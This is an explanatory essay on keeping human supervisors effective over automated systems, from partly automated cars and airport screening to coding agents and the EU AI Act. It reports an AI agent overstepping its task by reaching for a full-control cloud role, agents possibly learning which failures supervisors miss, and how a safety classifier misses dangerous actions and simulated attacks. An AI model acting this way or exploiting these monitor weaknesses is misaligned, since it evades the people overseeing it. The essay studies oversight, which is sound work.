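Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 owners of partly automated cars. At the time, Ford's and Nissan's systems allowed cooperative steering, while Tesla's and General Motors' stopped centring the car whenever the driver steered. Owners said what they would do in three situations, shown in videos of their own make of car: driving on an empty road, then passing a pickup truck and trailer that was driving along the edge of its lane, then passing one that had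 been swerving in and out of its lane.

In the more unnerving situations, owners of cooperative systems were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would drive hands-free, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. The type of system did not have this effect on an empty road.

This is weaker evidence than a road experiment, because people described what they would do and had chosen their own cars. It is also unclear why the type of system would matter, because most owners in every group believed their car allowed shared steering, including those whose cars did not. If the design affects behaviour, it probably does so through habits formed while driving rather than through what owners know about it.

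The main argument against cooperative steering is that drivers may lose track of whether the system is on. Switching the system off when the driver steers is meant to prevent this confusion, but so many owners misunderstood their systems that it does not seem to do so. IIHS recommends cooperative steering in *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024), the protocol behind its ratings, because a system that switches off may discourage drivers from staying physically involved.

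Shared steering cannot keep a driver involved if it is optional, though. BlueCruise allows shared steering, but it also let the Ford driver in San Antonio take his hands off the wheel, and he did not steer before the crash.

### Planted errors

Airports plant false threats on a large scale, using software called threat image projection. Since around 2000, it has inserted pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. When screeners notice a threat, they press a button, and the software shows whether it had added one. If they miss a false threat, the software displays a message saying so.

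Planted errors let an employer measure what share of errors reviewers catch, which is otherwise very hard to measure. Suppose an AI makes about ten mistakes in 10,000 outputs. The employer learns only about those that reviewers catch or that cause trouble later. If it also plants 100 errors and reviewers find 60, it knows that they catch about 60% of planted errors, give or take ten percentage points. Scores for individual reviewers are much less precise. Someone who finds 16 of 20 planted errors could easily have a true detection rate from about 60% to 95%.

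Planted errors also reduce misses by making errors more common, which counters the low-prevalence effect, and by giving supervisors feedback about their misses, which they otherwise rarely get.

In the earlier signal-detection example, a reviewer who treats all mistakes as equally bad would catch under 1% of an AI's errors if one output in 1,000 were wrong. If planted errors raised the share of wrong outputs to one in ten, the reviewer's best threshold for rejecting an output would be much lower, and the reviewer would catch about 46% of errors. But the reviewer would also reject almost 2% of the correct outputs, up from almost none. In a batch of 10,000, that means catching four or five of about ten real errors while rejecting about 160 correct outputs. Planting errors at this rate is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than about 35 times as bad as a false rejection, even before counting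 the time reviewers spend on the planted errors.

People who find many planted errors may also decide that the machine is less reliable than it is and overrule it when it is right. Others may assume that anything suspicious is a test. Both reactions are more likely if planted errors look different from real ones, which also makes the measured detection rate misleading. The employer has to remove every planted error that reviewers miss so that it does no damage.

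Real threats are so rare that it is hard to establish whether false images help screeners catch them. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover government investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although US airports had used false images for years. The investigators tested the whole checkpoint, including body searches, and not just the X-ray screens, so the result does not show that the images failed, only that regularly testing one part of a job can leave serious weaknesses elsewhere.

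#### Errors in training and in daily work

An organisation can also plant errors only during training, which costs less. In the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey described earlier, this led people to check a diagnostic aid's advice more thoroughly, but did not clearly make them less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. After a single training session, someone who spends months with a reliable machine will still rarely see it fail.

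Some consultants now recommend planting errors in the AI output that people review. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Leigh Coney suggests that companies periodically insert errors, record whether reviewers find them and share the results anonymously with the team. Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check an output, because high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency.

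Anthropic's experiment shows that planting a dangerous command is a way to measure how well people supervise coding agents, and employers could safely test their developers the same way. However, the experiment did not test whether people become more careful once they expect such commands, which would be the main reason to plant them in daily work.

### Judging before seeing the advice

People who see a machine's answer first tend to judge whether it looks plausible instead of working out their own. Software can prevent this with a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people stop and think when making a decision.

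In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants chose how to change an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates while keeping the flavour similar, with help from a simulated AI that sometimes gave wrong advice. One design made people give an answer before they saw the advice, then let them change it. Another showed the advice only if they asked for it, and the third made them wait for it. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately.

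People followed wrong advice less often with the forcing designs than with immediate explanations, although no design eliminated the problem. They gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chose by user satisfaction would tend to pick the designs that left people most dependent on the AI. The forcing designs helped people who generally enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

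Later experiments suggest that making an early judgement makes people more independent of the AI without necessarily making them better at telling good advice from bad. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They also found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Perhaps they became attached to an answer once they had written it down. The extra step did not make them slower.

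The value of this independence depends on who is more accurate. Suppose a radiologist is right 80% of the time and the AI 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 76% of cases, only the AI in 19%, and only the radiologist in 4%. A design that makes the radiologist keep more of their own answers in all these disagreements will do harm nearly five times as often as it helps. A design has to make people better at recognising the 4% of cases where only they are right, and it is not obvious that a provisional answer does that.

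In a 2024 experiment with logic puzzles, Siddharth Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues found that time pressure changed which kinds of AI assistance were most useful. People who tended to overrely on the AI also used each kind differently from those who did not. A single design is therefore unlikely to suit both a clinician with an hour to plan a treatment and one in a crowded emergency department.

Judgement-first designs fit one-off decisions, such as a diagnosis or a loan, better than continuous supervision. A driver cannot decide how to steer before the car does. A programmer who had to write each command before seeing the agent's would gain little from the agent. But the programmer could write down which files and servers a task should affect before reading the agent's plan, and compare the two. In the earlier example of an agent asked to clean up old branches, a note saying "only on my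 computer" would have exposed the misunderstanding before the agent tried to delete anything on the shared server.

### Whether supervising agents weakens the supervisor

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) bring together many of these measures and apply them to AI agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent erodes the abilities needed to supervise it.

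Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce more material than anyone can examine closely, so people approve their steps using shortcuts. They gather less evidence themselves and get less practice at the underlying task, which makes them worse at judging the next step. Bainbridge made the same argument about plant operators, but Mitchell and colleagues add that companies may use people's approvals to train or evaluate their agents. If tired supervisors approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could reward agents for producing more of them, making careful supervision even harder. An agent might also learn which kinds of failure its supervisors tend to miss.

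The paper makes a reasonable case that this could happen, but its evidence is mostly indirect. It includes developers' personal accounts and research on people who use AI for their own work, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. The most relevant research it cites found that experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but they do not show that the developers' abilities had declined.

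The claim also combines effects that work on different timescales. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which may have been fatigue that rest would cure. Skill takes longer to lose and to recover. To test the paper's central claim, researchers would have to measure how well people catch planted errors before and after several months of supervising agents, and compare them with similar people who did the same work by hand.

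#### The proposed measures

Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen measures in six groups. The table gives examples from each group, with some of the most relevant evidence.

| Group | Examples | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Judging before seeing advice; verifying an action before it goes ahead | Buçinca and colleagues on advice; poor results for agents' ordinary permission prompts |
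| Decision design | Limits on what an agent may do alone; reviewing actions in batches; automated checks | Anthropic's automated check, which blocked 89% of dangerous commands |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review time and refusals; planted errors; audits | Anthropic's planted command |
| Training | Regular work without AI; learning to notice one's own fatigue | Bahner and colleagues on failures in training |
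| Workload | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Mackworth's clock test |
| Role design | Qualified reviewers who do not benefit from approval; rewards for careful checking | Yin and colleagues' model of pay |

Only a few of these results, mainly those from Anthropic's experiment, come from people supervising agents. In that experiment, people using ordinary permission prompts refused just 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The paper proposes a more demanding check, such as asking people what assumption their approval rests on, which might work better. But developers who approve prompts by habit could also start answering such questions by habit.

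Some of the measures conflict with the limits on interruptions discussed earlier, since questions at important moments add to the number of requests. Mitchell and colleagues want several measures used together, and argue that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits work even after the supervisor's judgement has slipped. They acknowledge that tracking how people review is workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of paying attention. Tesla drivers, for example, learned to satisfy the torque sensor without paying attention.

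Several proposals also assume an organisation with staff to spare. The paper is mainly about users who supervise their own agents, yet it recommends that whoever approves an agent's output should not benefit from it. A programmer working alone always benefits from the output and has no colleague to share shifts with.

#### The objections

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate a search engine's results but must authorise an agent's actions while keeping track of a long plan. They also think agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. These are reasons why adapting may be harder, but they don't prove that people will fail to adapt. Experienced Claude Code users do change how they supervise, though it is unclear whether they prevent more harm.

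Better explanations and records of what the agent did are part of the solution, and the paper proposes several such improvements, but they are not enough. An explanation helps only a person who has the energy and knowledge to examine it, and it can make a wrong action more convincing. Buçinca and colleagues' comparison of explanations with forcing designs supports this argument.

The third objection is that better-aligned agents will make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on people's preferences is a poor way to build them if people prefer fluent, agreeable output that discourages checking. They add that some failures are inevitable in systems that must serve people with conflicting needs.

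The paper says much less about the cost of these measures. In American Banker's article, Patrick Hall of George Washington University imagines an agent preparing loan documents in three minutes and a person then spending 11 hours verifying them, which is slower than doing the job without AI. Breaks, second reviewers and practice without the agent all reduce the time the agent saves. For low-risk work, a well-calibrated supervisor might reasonably refuse most of the measures, and an employer that imposed them everywhere would pay for attention it did not need.

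Planted commands are a fairly inexpensive way to test which measures are worth using. Researchers could repeat Anthropic's experiment with some testers taking regular breaks, or answering a question before each risky approval, and compare how many dangerous commands each group refused. Because each tester sees only one dangerous command, the researchers would need about 530 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the refusal rate from 13.6% to 20%.

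## Removing the need for a supervisor

All measures that keep a supervisor attentive take time or effort, and people find ways around some of them. Designers can instead stop depending on someone who only watches. They can automate a task completely within narrow limits and leave the rest to people, let the person do the work while the machine monitors it, or have a second machine check the first.

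### Google's filmed commuters

In autumn 2012, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had software that could drive on a motorway under supervision. The project lent Lexus cars to volunteers, all Google employees, for their commutes. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes how the volunteers merged onto the motorway by hand, settled into a lane and switched the system on. Google had told them to pay attention all the time, they had signed forms promising to do so, and they knew that cameras were recording them. According to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, they had agreed that Google would take the car away if they broke the rules.

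The volunteers liked the system. One said she suddenly had the energy to exercise and cook dinner for her family after work. But they did not keep their promise to watch the road. At 65 mph (105 km/h), one turned round to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. In 2017 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, showed reporters some footage. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) describes people napping, putting on make-up and fiddling with their phones at up to 56 mph (90 km/h). Krafcik said that a couple of days after the napping incident, the company decided to work only on cars that needed no human intervention. Until then, it had seen motorway driving as a quick way to get a product on the market.

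In its own account, Waymo puts more weight on how hard it is to hand control back to a driver who has relaxed. It also wanted to serve people who cannot drive.

Neither account includes the number of volunteers or how often they looked away, and Waymo had a commercial interest in cars that need no supervisor. Krafcik joined in 2015, after the decision. Still, the volunteers had stronger reasons to pay attention than most car owners do. If people nap while their employer is filming them, a warning in an owner's manual is unlikely to keep other drivers alert.

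By 2017 Waymo was carrying passengers around Phoenix, Arizona, in minivans that gave them two driving controls, one to start the ride and one to ask the car to pull over. The company limited the service to well-mapped roads where it had tested extensively. Such limits make full automation easier because the software has to handle every situation only within a small area.

A sandbox, which is an isolated space on a computer, does something similar for a coding agent. The agent can work inside it without anyone approving each step, because the sandbox contains the damage it can do. But Anthropic points out that someone has to configure each new capability, and that tasks needing the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation.

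Waymo designed its product to work without a supervisor but still needed supervisors during development. In June 2018, one of its test drivers dozed off after about an hour on a California motorway, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June*. The driver's foot pressed the accelerator, which switched off the automation. The driver did not respond to the warnings, and the minivan hit the central barrier. Nobody was injured.

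### The cliff-edge principle

Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, propose a general rule that would have led to the same decision. Under this rule, designers should hold automation back and keep a person in active control until the automation can do the whole task with perfect reliability, then switch directly to full automation. They call this the "cliff-edge" principle because people's involvement drops all at once instead of gradually through the levels of automation.

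Their argument builds on Bainbridge's account of how automation leaves people with leftover duties while their skills fade. They add the psychologist James Reason's 1987 point that automation tends to work best in easy conditions, when people need it least, and to hand control to them in hard ones.

The rule applies to complex tasks that need conscious control. Young and Stanton accept automation of a self-contained part of a task, such as stability control in a car, especially where people could not respond well enough themselves, as with fighter jets that are impossible to fly without a computer. They also accept safety systems that stay in the background until needed, and machines for simple jobs, such as dishwashers. None of these depends on a person to watch for failures.

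For everything else, they would use the same sensors to inform people. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead, partly to prevent rear-end collisions. A car could instead display the distance and warn when the gap is closing, leaving the pedals to the driver. Better brake lights might help with no automation at all. But Stanton had warned in earlier work that drivers given technology to help them see might change their behaviour in ways that cancel the safety benefit.

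The paper is a short review of other people's research. Its claim that anything between human and automatic control "only causes problems" is too strong, because the meta-analysis that supports the lumberjack effect also linked more automation to better routine performance.

Perfect reliability is also more than safety requires. Suppose people crash once in every million kilometres and an unsupervised car crashes once in every two million. If designers wait until the car is perfect, people will have one extra crash for every two million kilometres they drive in the meantime.

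Young and Stanton discuss a version of this objection from the design researcher Don Norman, who argued in 2015 that automated cars would cause some accidents, but fewer than distracted drivers do. They also cite Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who estimated in 2017 that automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. These arguments support using imperfect cars that are safer than human drivers, but they don't show that cars needing a supervisor are safer. The fairest comparison of crash rates described earlier found no clear benefit from partial automation.

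Another reply is that engineers cannot reach full automation without the experience that partial systems provide, since cars on public roads meet situations that nobody thought to test. Waymo's history supports part of this, because the company skipped the partly automated product but still needed people to supervise its test cars. Under this approach, paid staff do the watching instead of every owner, and a company can train them, rotate them and put them in pairs. Uber's crash in Tempe shows that a company can fail to do this properly. Engineers can also run the software without letting it control the car while a person drives, and compare its choices with the driver's. This requires no supervision, but it cannot show how other road users would have reacted to the software's choices.

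### Letting the machine watch the person

Automatic emergency braking reverses the usual roles. The person drives, while sensors track the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing. If a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked enough, the car brakes.

The best evidence comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA share data. MITRE's *PARTS partnering to advance traffic safety* (2025) summarises a study that used police records of 21.2 million crashes in 16 US states to examine cars from model years 2015 to 2023. Cars with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes. The version designed to detect pedestrians reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by only 9%.

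This arrangement gives the tedious part of the job to a computer, which does not get bored. Because the driver is still driving, they stay in practice and know what the car is doing. If the automatic braking fails to react, an attentive driver is no worse off than in a car without automatic braking.

The driver could still become careless. If a driver makes a dangerous mistake in a share *h* of situations and the machine corrects a share *b* of those mistakes, the uncorrected failure rate is

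*h* × (1 − *b*).

If the system corrects half of drivers' mistakes, they would have to make twice as many to cancel the benefit. The PARTS figures come from ordinary drivers on real roads, so they already include the effect of any carelessness the system encourages.

The benefit also grew as the technology improved, from 46% fewer front-to-rear crashes in model years 2015–2017 to 52% fewer in 2021–2023. If there were a complacency valley, the benefit would have shrunk. But this was not a randomised experiment, so cars with and without the system may differ in other equipment or in who drives them.

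Automatic braking works less well as a backup for partial automation than for a human driver, because a driver who has handed over steering and speed may not be watching. In the San Antonio crash, the driver, the partial automation and the automatic braking all failed to respond to a stationary car.

Reversing the roles also saves the person no work. A programmer who wrote all the code and let an AI look for mistakes would avoid approval fatigue but lose most of the time an agent saves. The arrangement suits tasks where people want the machine mainly for safety.

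### A machine that checks the machine

Claude Code's auto mode keeps the agent working and has another AI model handle routine approvals. This model is the automated check in Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans.

The agent can read and search files without a check, because this changes nothing. It can also make unchecked edits to files inside the user's project, where version control lets people review the changes. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them. These include commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

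The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification could not influence the classifier's decision. Its instructions are to consider what an action would really do, and whether the user authorised that action or only the goal behind it.

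The check has two stages. A quick yes-or-no judgement errs on the side of blocking, and anything it flags gets a slower review with written reasoning. In a sample of employees' work, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both stages together blocked 0.4%.

More than 20 default rules cover four kinds of danger:

- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation
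- weakening security, for example by switching off logs
- relying on code, credentials or services that the user has not approved
- bypassing reviews or interfering with other people's work.

In one case at Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing information. The agent tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account, and the classifier blocked the attempt.

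After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average to reach 20 blocks. Three false alarms in a row should also be rare, unless the agent keeps retrying similar actions. A person who gets these requests therefore has more reason to suspect a problem than someone prompted for every command. But the fallback doesn't catch dangerous actions that the classifier allows.

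Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on.

#### Trusting the checker

One objection is that auto mode only moves the complacency valley up a level, because people now trust the checker instead of the agent. Accounts from users make this plausible. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, for Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Zhou runs three or four sessions at once, checks on them when necessary, and once left an agent working from 10 pm to 5 am.

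Other habits look more like well-placed attention. Zhou switches back to manual approval when the agent reviews colleagues' code for him. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, checks each step by hand when an agent works on production infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so other users may be less selective.

Many people already pay so little attention that stopping altogether would make little difference, since Anthropic's testers caught hardly any of the commands that the classifier missed.

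People may also let agents attempt more once they trust the classifier. The testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands and the classifier allowed 11%, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before the classifier let as many through as the testers did. If a careful reviewer who catches 95% of them switched to auto mode, the number that get through would more than double, even if the agent attempted no more than before.

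#### Shared blind spots

The classifier is also a Claude model, so it may misunderstand a request in the same way as the agent. Suppose the classifier normally catches 89% of dangerous actions, and an agent attempts 100 of them. If 20 come from a misunderstanding that both models share, the classifier might catch none of those and 71 of the other 80, so 29 would get through instead of 11.

Anthropic's tests do not measure this overlap, but they suggest that an agent's real mistakes can be hard for the classifier to catch. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample also came from actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so it leaves out any danger that nobody noticed.

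In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change to a program has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Users know what they meant and can often settle such questions easily, so human approval could still help in these cases.

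Outside testers can find weaknesses that a developer overlooks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic examples of simulated attacks that had got past the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%.

A checker from another developer might share fewer blind spots with the agent, though models trained on similar material could still make similar mistakes. Fixed restrictions do not depend on a model's judgement. Nuro's engineers ban the most dangerous commands, and Gusto limits what its agents can access.

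### Whether people improve a stronger model's work

Removing a human reviewer does not lower quality if the reviewer does not improve the result. A trial at Yale suggests that people can even make a strong model's work worse, though it tested people working with AI rather than reviewing finished work.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work without AI or with one of 13 language models. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising financial reports and evaluating contracts. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable answer and another $15 if it scored at least 5.

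For the analytical and writing tasks, Merali also collected answers from the models alone. People without AI scored an average of 3.5 on these tasks. The approximate averages for the weaker and stronger models were:

| | Model alone | Person using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 3.3 to 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Strongest models | 5 to 6 | 4.3 |

People improved on the weaker models' answers, but scored lower with the strongest models than those models did alone. Better models still helped people work faster. Each year of progress in the models cut the time taken by about 8% across all the tasks.

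In *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, a summary on LessWrong, Merali says it is unknown why people did not benefit from the stronger models' higher quality. They may have asked narrower questions than the full task Merali gave the models, or used only part of a good answer. Merali suggests that people settle for a fixed standard of work. But the average of 4.3 was below the level needed for the bonus, so people using the strongest models could often have doubled their pay by submitting the model's own answer.

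Readers of that summary objected that the results were noisy and might depend on one or two models. One reader put the slope of Merali's fitted line at −0.03 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. Given the reported *p*-value of about 0.85, the rough 95% range for that slope is −0.3 to 0.3. The models alone improved by 0.51 points for the same increase, so people probably lost some of the improvement in quality but may have kept as much as half of it.

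Better models could help more if people used them differently. Qi and Wang (2026) argue in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* that the value of a more capable AI depends on how it changes people's beliefs and effort.

Average grades are also a poor measure of rare, serious failures, which are the usual reason for keeping a supervisor. A model could average 6 out of 7 and still occasionally invent a figure that costs a client millions. In that case, an employer might ask a reviewer to check only the figures in each report.

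### What EU law requires

Companies cannot always remove the supervisor, because the law may require human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring, lending and policing, and some that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

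- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

The article does not require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum detection rate. A provider could therefore use an automated check as one safeguard, but people must still be able to oversee the system. For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

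None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. As of October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

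Making people aware of automation bias may not help much, since general warnings had little effect in the experiments described earlier. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can explain the risk to a hospital but cannot make sure that the hospital's radiologists have time to check each result.

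Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what an AI agent has done or when to stop it. That person may also take the blame for failures they had no real chance of preventing.

Passi and Singh think agents will always need human oversight, but they do not want it to rest on the user alone. They recommend that developers make it easier to set an agent's limits before it starts, and that employers give overseers enough time, training and authority. They also want organisations to have access to records of what went wrong to help them investigate failures. Setting limits and auditing records both use human judgement without requiring anyone to keep watching for a rare failure. An audit comes too late to prevent an irreversible action, though, so someone has to rule out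 such actions before the agent starts.
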